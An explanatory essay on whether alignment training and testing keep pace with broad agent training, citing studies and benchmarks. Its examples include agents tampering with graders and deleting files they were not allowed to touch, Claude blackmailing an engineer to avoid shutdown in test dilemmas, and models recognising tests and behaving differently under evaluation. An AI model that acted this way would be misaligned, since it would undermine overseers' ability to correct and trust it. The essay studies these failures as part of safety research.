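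The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

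| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models differ in size, ability, safety training and how carefully their developers repaired faulty graders, so these rates don't show the effect of broad or narrow training. A developer could train in thousands of environments and get a low rate by removing most of the exploits, or train in a few faulty ones and get a high rate.

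Ability alone could produce large differences in how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, for most of the five models tested, cheating became more common as tasks became harder. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on Gray Swan's scenarios because it can complete more of them honestly. Instructions to obey the rules also reduced cheating without eliminating it, so a model's cheating rate depends partly on the wording of the test.

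## Whether alignment training must be as broad as capability training

Developers train agents to make them more capable and to shape how they behave. The second kind, alignment training, might reward a model for admitting a mistake or for refusing to help with a crime. Capability training can now span thousands of environments. If alignment training covers far fewer, a model may become able to act in settings where nobody has taught it how to behave.

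Suppose our household robot started out as a voice assistant and learned to refuse when somebody asked for help opening a neighbour's letters. Later it got arms and practised a thousand chores. One day, while searching for a missing bill, it finds the neighbour's post on the doormat. Nobody has made an improper request, so the situation is unlike those in which it learned to refuse. Whether it opens the letters depends on whether it learned something about privacy or only how to answer a certain kind of question.

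A developer can't train on every way an agent might misbehave. If each of 2,000 environments offered ten ways to misbehave, there would be 20,000 kinds of scenario to write and grade. Alignment training therefore has to affect behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment, in an essay that Reece (2026) quotes in *Alignment and distrust*.

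### Safety training without tools

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the environments that trained Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but Claude 4 sometimes behaved very badly in tests that gave it tools and a fictional dilemma. In one test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model can use for blackmail.

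Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour: the safety training rewarded the wrong behaviour, the capability training had a bad side effect, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Where safety training gave no guidance, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

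Two findings support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell after the researchers trained the underlying model on 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories did not focus on blackmail.

The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving when they continued with reinforcement learning, but the environments they used targeted harmlessness. The improvement therefore makes it unlikely that the safety rewards were at fault, but it is only weak evidence about whether capability training was.

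### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model did not act unethically. Training on these responses had surprisingly little effect. It worked much better when they generated the responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical obligations, then removed the instructions before training.

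In a third dataset, the user, not the model, faces the dilemma, and the model has nothing to gain and no action to take. The user asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval.

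The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | about 1% |
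| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of test-like cases with about a twenty-eighth of the text, but the advice scenarios did little by themselves. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Similarly, adding ethical reasoning to the answers in the test-like cases had a much larger effect than adding the cases themselves.

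### A test that the training has spoiled

Training on cases like the test also makes a good result harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that some training has improved a model's behaviour in general or only in the situations it covered. A model with the general improvement would pass the test 95% of the time. After training on test-like cases, a model with only the narrow improvement would pass just as often, so a pass would leave the probability of a general improvement at 50%. After training on advice, a model with only the narrow improvement might pass just 10% of the time, because the improvement would rarely extend to the test. A pass would then raise the probability of a general improvement to about 90%.

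Anthropic's results suggest that this danger is real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the test-like cases and almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models also differed in other ways, so a comparison between experimental versions of Sonnet 4 is cleaner. The version trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, ahead of both versions trained on test-like cases.

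But training aimed at a known failure does not have to be this narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to audits with longer conversations. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that worked on only one.

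### Tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety directly. They started with chat environments on many topics. Most of these environments were built around a harmful request or an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers then made new versions that kept the user messages but added a list of tools and used longer, more varied standing instructions. The new versions were still quite unlike the tests, because the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present.

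Models trained on a mixture of old and new versions improved faster on the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction, but as small but significant in its detailed account. The experiment changed the tools and the instructions together, so either could have caused the effect.

A model that has only refused harmful requests in plain chats may partly associate refusal with plain chats. Putting the same requests in other settings broke that association. This is much like varying the harness, which improved agents' skills in Bai and colleagues' experiments. It is one of the easier ways to broaden alignment training because it needs no new requests. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was one remedy for the misbehaviour that followed reward hacking.

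### Rewarding good behaviour in a twentieth of training

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes a set of artificial conversations for reinforcement learning. The conversations were designed around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains that included health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own grading criteria. In one, a user asks whether a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier really exists, and the assistant earns reward for plainly retracting the claim.

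These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone with the same amount of computation. The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health benchmarks built by other researchers or teams. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 benchmarks, and the model did significantly worse on three.

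The model also refused more often than the baseline. It refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases where both models answered.

Another possibility is that the model had learned to recognise tests. It did better on 14 of the 16 benchmarks that drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, but the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The benchmarks measure different things, so the gap has several possible causes, but the smaller figure may be a better guide to what users would notice.

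In one experiment, the special 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, and its scores were an average of 11.3 points higher across all 19. Although none of the health conversations were about programming, its score for not cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

As at Anthropic, the situations alone weren't enough. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the 15 traits, but on none when they kept the conversations from all the domains and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

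### How much variety alignment needs

Both companies' results suggest that developers don't need alignment data for every case their capability data covers. Training on advice to users changed what a model did with tools, and training on conversations about health changed how a model wrote code. Skills transferred much less between environments in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

One plausible reason is that skills depend on facts a model has to learn for each new environment, such as what a tool does. But a model already knows from pretraining what honesty is, so alignment training may only have to make it act on that knowledge more consistently. Emergent misalignment seems to be the reverse process, in which training makes a model act on that knowledge less consistently.

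If all good behaviour came from a single underlying tendency, improving behaviour in one area would improve it in all the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a tendency in the scores of OpenAI models on many alignment tests. The strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. This is some support for a shared tendency, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, so a model that becomes more truthful may still be careless about irreversible damage.

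Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diverse data is critical, whereas OpenAI's health experiment suggests that training on one domain can be quite effective. Neither study varied the number of domains while keeping the number of conversations fixed, so neither isolates the effect of variety. The health-only model's larger average gain doesn't show that one domain is better than twelve, because the two averages come from different sets of tests.

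The disagreement may be partly about what should vary. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes between the types of decision in the training data and the contexts in which they arise. Conversations about health share a context, but they can call for many decisions, such as whether to admit an error, resist a user's pressure or warn about a danger that nobody mentioned. Anthropic's test-like cases could be set in any kind of organisation, but the decision was nearly always whether to do something unethical to achieve a goal. Varying the decisions may therefore matter more than varying the contexts. The experiment with unused tools shows that contexts matter too, though apparently less.

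The essay also warns that broader training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. For example, a developer might train a model on how it should run the world if given the chance, and a capable model might work out that the developer would never give it that chance.

### Documents that explain the intended behaviour

A developer can tell the model what the training cases have in common instead of adding more cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification, a statement of how it should behave and why. Fine-tuning then uses examples of that behaviour.

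The simplest experiment used opinions about cheese. Two copies of a small model were first trained on documents about different specifications. One specification attributed a set of cheese preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on politics.

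Documents can address the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralisation. The agent trained on red crosses needed further examples to separate colour from shape, but a document can specify in words whether the goal depends on colour or shape.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on dilemmas in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. These differed greatly from the fine-tuning examples, which were short conversations. Documents and fine-tuning together cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning but no documents left it at 48% and 14%, respectively. Adding documents reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a similar result by a factor of 10 to 60. In the second model, however, documents gave no advantage when there were enough fine-tuning examples with reasoning.

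They also compared two ways of expanding a specification with five rules. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other added detailed sub-rules to cover more cases. The two expanded versions were about the same length, and both improved behaviour in new situations. But explanations were better at stopping the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. The first model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

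### When the effect disappears

Other experiments with such documents have been less successful. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work, or hire the cheapest crew. A model with about 110 billion parameters was trained on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest.

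When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change.

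The result is less surprising given that the other 98% of examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 were evidence about which one to follow. A few informative levels helped correct the agents' goal in CoinRun, but here a few examples had the opposite effect. If some capability training rewards cheating, as the previous section gave reasons to expect, the rewarded attempts could act like the 164 examples, although Baines and colleagues did not test this.

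The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but fine-tuning demonstrated only five. The model learned those five fully, with or without the documents. It followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect was weaker still when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of AIs following them.

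In another experiment, models read about an invented version of Python and then trained on solutions that used four of its unusual rules. Their use of four other rules they had read about declined during this training. So demonstrating only part of a specification can weaken a model's adherence to the rest.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition in invented settings, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. But an experiment by a leading developer was also discouraging. OpenAI trained one model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs choose to behave well, and another on a similar amount in which they choose to behave badly (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, March 2026). Both models then had reasoning training on mathematics, programming and questions. The first model gave better answers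 to multiple-choice questions that were close to the documents. On tests where the models acted as agents, both had about the same average scores as a model trained on neither set.

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. That may explain much of the difference from the results of Li and colleagues, who found that neither documents nor fine-tuning alone came close to the effect of the two combined. OpenAI's documents also differed in that they described AIs making choices and did not set out a specification.

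It is unclear how well the benefits survive large amounts of capability training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but again the environments targeted harmlessness, so the later training encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, the benefit of the documents shrank from 34% to 8% when the model learned the ambiguous assignments by reinforcement learning without written reasoning instead of by imitation.

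Anthropic's assessment has also become more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of a team that investigates such failures, not an experimental result. Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* since Claude Opus 4.5, released a year before the update.

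## Testing and monitoring an agent that can pursue many goals

If alignment training works only in some contexts, developers have to find out which ones. This is manageable for an agent with one job. Suppose our household robot only fetches cups, and it breaks none in 300 independent test runs. If it broke 1% of cups, it would get through 300 runs without a breakage only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). We can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1% in situations like those we sampled. If every run used the same shelf, the test would tell us little about how the robot handles other shelves.

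Suppose the robot does 2,000 kinds of task and we want the same assurance about each. That takes 600,000 runs, but if 100 of the kinds had a failure rate of exactly 1%, about five of them would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 2,000 at once, we would need about 1,055 runs of each, or 2.1 million in total.

### When results can be pooled

A smaller test uses 300 tasks drawn at random from everything the robot will be asked to do. If the robot fails none of them, its average failure rate across all its work is probably below 1%. But the test covers at most 300 of the 2,000 kinds of task. If all kinds are equally common and the robot floods the kitchen every time it defrosts the freezer, the test has an 86% chance of missing the problem.

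It makes sense to pool results across tasks that fail for the same reasons. Fetching a red cup and fetching a blue one use the same movements, so a test of either is evidence about both. But defrosting a freezer can fail in ways that cup-fetching tests would not reveal, however many are run.

One compromise is to pick 60 kinds at random and run each 300 times. If all 60 pass, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 2,000 kinds have a failure rate above 1%. This takes 18,000 runs instead of 600,000, but up to about 100 kinds could still exceed that rate without being identified. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage such a kind could do.

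### Predicting performance from general abilities

Developers could skip some tests if an agent's results on old tasks predicted its results on new ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to make such predictions. The method rates the demands of each task on 18 scales, then estimates a system's ability on each scale from how its success changes as the demands increase. In one example, a system's success rate falls from 62% to 40% because the mix of tasks has changed, while its estimated ability stays at 4.3.

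We can predict whether a system will succeed at a new task by comparing its abilities with the task's demands. If our robot navigates well but handles small objects badly, we can expect it to succeed at carrying laundry upstairs and fail at threading a needle, without testing either. Each test run provides evidence about abilities that many tasks share, so the number of runs need not grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

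The predictions are less reliable for tasks that are harder than the tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) builds profiles of eight abilities from 19,535 benchmark questions. No question reaches level 5 on any ability, and few reach level 4. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2, so good results are weak evidence of how well a system would handle a difficult contract.

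These profiles also describe only a system's abilities, so they don't predict how it will choose to behave. For example, a robot's skill with paper predicts whether it could open a neighbour's letters neatly, but not whether it would open them.

### What environments and tests cost

The run counts above are calculations, but buyers and sellers have reported some actual prices. Barber and Denain gathered information for the research organisation Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

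At those prices, writing one new test task for each of 2,000 kinds would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Writing a separate task for each of the 600,000 runs would cost between $120 million and $1.2 billion. Developers can avoid most of this cost by generating tasks automatically or repeating them, but repeating a task shows only how much the agent's behaviour varies in one situation.

Training accounts for most of the demand for environments. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. There seems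 to be no public total for spending on evaluation, so it is hard to say whether testing has kept pace with the breadth of training.

### Fewer tasks left to test on

Broad training can also leave developers with fewer held-out tests. The same environment can be used for training or testing, and once developers train on a benchmark, it is no longer held out. According to Barber and Denain, the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for training environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. A large training collection is also more likely to contain something close to a test by accident, as RLVE's collection of puzzles did. A good score may then reflect only practice at that kind of task.

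Tests can lose their value without such training. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, but its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and online code discussions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This happened because the test was public and the model could search the web, so it is not evidence about the breadth of the model's training.

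### Recognising a test

A test is also less informative if the agent detects it and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use across 746 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

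Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models.

The EvalDetectBench models were asked directly, and a model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted. On the other hand, a model may recognise a test and not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test. (Test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the signals may partly reflect those differences.)

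Two studies trace this recognition to particular stages of training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya, reports that during o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. o3 also mentioned graders and oversight more often, even in a test where the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

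In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk compared two versions of an open model. The only difference was that the later version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. It was roughly twice as likely to mention being tested. Across the checkpoints they measured during reinforcement learning, the rate of such mentions rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

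Neither study shows that variety causes models to recognise tests. OpenAI trained its model in diverse environments but did not compare it with one trained in fewer. The Olmo result points to the amount of reinforcement learning, since the data stayed the same. An agent trained in thousands of artificial environments could plausibly learn what they have in common, but more realistic environments could also make tests harder to distinguish from real use. An experiment could settle this by giving models the same amount of practice in 10, 100 or 1,000 environments and then measuring how well they recognise tests.

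### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so a bad result doesn't necessarily mean that a model is as unsafe in practice.

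Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference to their results. Telling them the test's purpose improved their results substantially, while giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the sentence also hinted at the purpose of the test. The experiment was small and quick, with only one environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

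Anthropic's reports leave it unclear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic said that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal signals appeared to link awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness affected behaviour, or whether the model behaved better or worse.

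Making tests more realistic may not be enough to stop models from recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, such as fake-looking files, from clues in the task itself. Many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so a model may reasonably suspect a test however convincing the files are. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this, finding that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. If agents start doing more kinds of high-stakes work, tests of that work may become harder to recognise.

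### Monitoring real work

Some failures will appear only in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits designed to find weaknesses. Monitoring covers the actual mix of tasks, including ones that nobody thought to test.

Models also seem to reason about graders less often in real use than in tests. OpenAI's study of o3 and later models confirmed reasoning about oversight or rewards in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. In a test with an impossible coding task, the released o3 reasoned about oversight or rewards 58.3% of the time. The models and tasks differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

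Monitoring is difficult because of false alarms. Suppose a fleet of robots completes a million tasks a day and ten go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless tasks would raise about 1,010 alarms, 99% of them false. A broader range of goals probably makes this worse. If a robot only fetches cups, a monitor can raise the alarm whenever it touches the mail. If the robot also sorts the mail, the monitor has to judge what the robot is doing with each letter. This argument rests on hypothetical examples rather than measured false alarm rates.

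### Asking an agent what it expects

Breadth could also help overseers, because they can test an agent that accepts many goals in many ways. As an earlier section explained, the agent's choices between carefully designed goals reveal how likely it thinks each outcome is. Overseers could use the world model recovered from these choices to find mistaken beliefs before they cause an accident. If the robot's choices imply that it expects a heavy drawer to stay on its rails, but we know the drawer tends to fall out, we can keep the robot away from it.

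Richens and colleagues argue that recovering a world model from an agent could remove an obstacle to safety methods that check the agent's plans against such a model. The obstacle is that agents may learn to act in environments that people can't model themselves. The recovered model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, when the agent's mistakes could also become more dangerous. An outside auditor could use the method without access to the agent's network.

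A recovered world model might also help overseers work out which goal an agent is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the world. Overseers could recover the model by giving the agent goals, then use it to interpret what the agent does when nobody has given it a goal. But identifying a goal completely requires knowing the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments, and ordinary behaviour usually fits more than one goal.

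The number of questions is a serious problem. Even the small environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With goals of 25 attempts, their basic procedure could need 50,000 questions, or about 10,000 if it used a search that halves the remaining range after each answer.

A house has far more possible states. If 20 objects can each be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements, and asking one question about each would take more than 3,000 years at a billion questions a second. Overseers would have to ask only about the parts that matter, such as the drawer, and assume that the position of the cups doesn't affect it. Richens and colleagues leave developing scalable methods to future work.

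The recovered model may also be wrong about rare accidents. The method relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals it is given, so if the agent recognised the questions as a test and deliberately chose badly, overseers would recover a false model.

### Whether training records help

A record of what an agent practised could show overseers where to look for failures. As reported earlier, Brown and Young used the goals in their agents' training to predict which objects the agents would pursue, and Anthropic traced some of Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that almost never included tools.

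Olmo's fine-tuning data are public, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could check why the model began to mention tests during fine-tuning. They found that 21% of the answers it had learned to imitate for 6,735 safety prompts mentioned the possibility of a test. The researchers couldn't do the same check for reinforcement learning because the developers had not released the model's attempts from that stage.

Training records need to be detailed to be useful. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, changing 2% of the examples reversed how the model usually behaved, and a summary of only the number and subjects of the tasks would not have shown the change. Even complete records can't show which of several goals an agent has learned when all of them fit its training.

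Publishing such records could also help models recognise tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from pretraining text. Cam thinks removing them would make it less useful for a model to reason about how it is graded, but says the case rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments. Developers could still give detailed records to auditors privately.

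## Building narrower agents and what it costs

An agent that can do 2,000 kinds of task is hard to test and monitor mainly because of that range, so some researchers propose building systems that do less. Instead of one household robot, a developer could sell a machine that fetches cups, another that loads dishwashers and a third that closes windows. How much safer this would be depends on what the developer limits. The best-known proposals differ on this, and some don't limit the number of goals.

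### What three proposals would limit

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described one alternative, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates the document and stops. Together the services could do nearly everything people want. Developing a new service is itself a task for services, so AI could improve rapidly without anyone building a single agent with long-term plans. The collection has many goals even though each service has few, and a service may be far better than any person at its own task.

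Drexler's bounds apply to time and resources, so a service could still pursue a fairly deep goal, such as designing a computer chip. Restricting services to immediate goals would be much stricter. The theorem described earlier shows that an agent can be competent at immediate goals without knowing how likely each outcome is, but few useful jobs can be finished in one step.

In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he thinks they need careful management. He argues that nobody should build a system with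 all three until it can be done safely.

Aguirre also says that control would require people to make the important decisions, and developers to offer a guarantee wherever a system acts by itself. The guarantee would state a probability of failure and give a reason to believe it. The 300 clean test runs in the previous section would support a failure probability of about 1%, which is much too high for a system that could do serious damage. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about programs will eventually support much lower figures.

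In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could consult it. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, so that other software can block the action if the chance is too high.

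| Proposal | Number of goals | Goal depth | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Few per service, many overall | Limited indirectly, by time and resources | Limited | Not limited |
| Aguirre | Limited if the system is also autonomous and highly capable | Not limited directly | Limited if the system is also general and highly capable | Limited if the system is also general and autonomous |
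| Bengio | None of its own, but any question allowed | No goals to pursue | Removed | Not limited |

Bengio's system would therefore have broad knowledge of the world but would not act on it. However, a developer could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which of ten actions is most likely to leave the kitchen clean and carrying out the answer. The proposal's safety depends both on how people train the system and on controlling what they connect to it.

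The breadth of an agent's goals is separate from how far ahead it plans and how closely it is supervised. A robot that has one goal and plans for months without supervision is as narrow as possible by number of goals, but neither Drexler nor Bengio would approve of it.

### Learning a hard skill without its parts

Narrow systems are a realistic alternative only if they can do their tasks well. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general ones, and that most specialised models are general models with some extra training. It tests one possible reason, that some skills may be learnable only after simpler ones.

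The test uses a puzzle about odd and even numbers. Suppose a network sees eight digits, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, and two switches, A and B. Each switch selects some of the digits, and the network has to say whether the selected digits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Nobody tells the network which digits each switch selects.

| Switches on | Digits selected | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
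| A | first to third | 2 | even |
| B | fourth to sixth | 1 | odd |
| A and B | first to sixth | 3 | odd |

A network that can already answer for A and for B can easily combine the two answers, because the total is odd when exactly one of the two separate counts is odd. A network trained only on the combined puzzle has to learn all six positions together, because learning only some of them doesn't improve its accuracy. Even if it has learned five, the remaining digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a 1 reverses the answer, so the network still does no better than chance.

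The main experiment used 64 digits and four switches, each selecting four digits, so the combined puzzle depended on 16. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple puzzles and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined puzzle, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined puzzle alone, and none learned it.

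The likely explanation is that the first layer of the network solves the four simple puzzles and the second layer combines the answers. Networks with a single hidden layer are less able to do this. They learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But they did better than deeper networks trained without the simple puzzles, so reusing answers from one layer in the next can't explain the whole benefit of the puzzles.

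The successful networks practised five closely related puzzles, and the experiment did not test whether unrelated ones would have helped. A developer of a narrow agent might therefore need to train it only on its main task and the parts of that task. The robot that makes tea would practise filling kettles but not closing windows. The difficulty is identifying the parts. They are obvious in the puzzle because the researchers built it from them, but nobody has a list of the simpler skills behind competent programming. Training on everything is a way to include those skills without having to identify them.

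Michaud and colleagues warn that the puzzle is fairly contrived and that they don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that developers can train a self-driving car without a large, varied body of text. Aguirre's examples also count against any general rule, since some systems that recognise speech or play games are better than people at those tasks but can do little else.

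### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer could train a broad model first and then remove what the job doesn't need. Pruning does this by deleting parts of the network, such as individual neurons. Distillation instead trains a small new network to imitate the large one's output on the chosen task.

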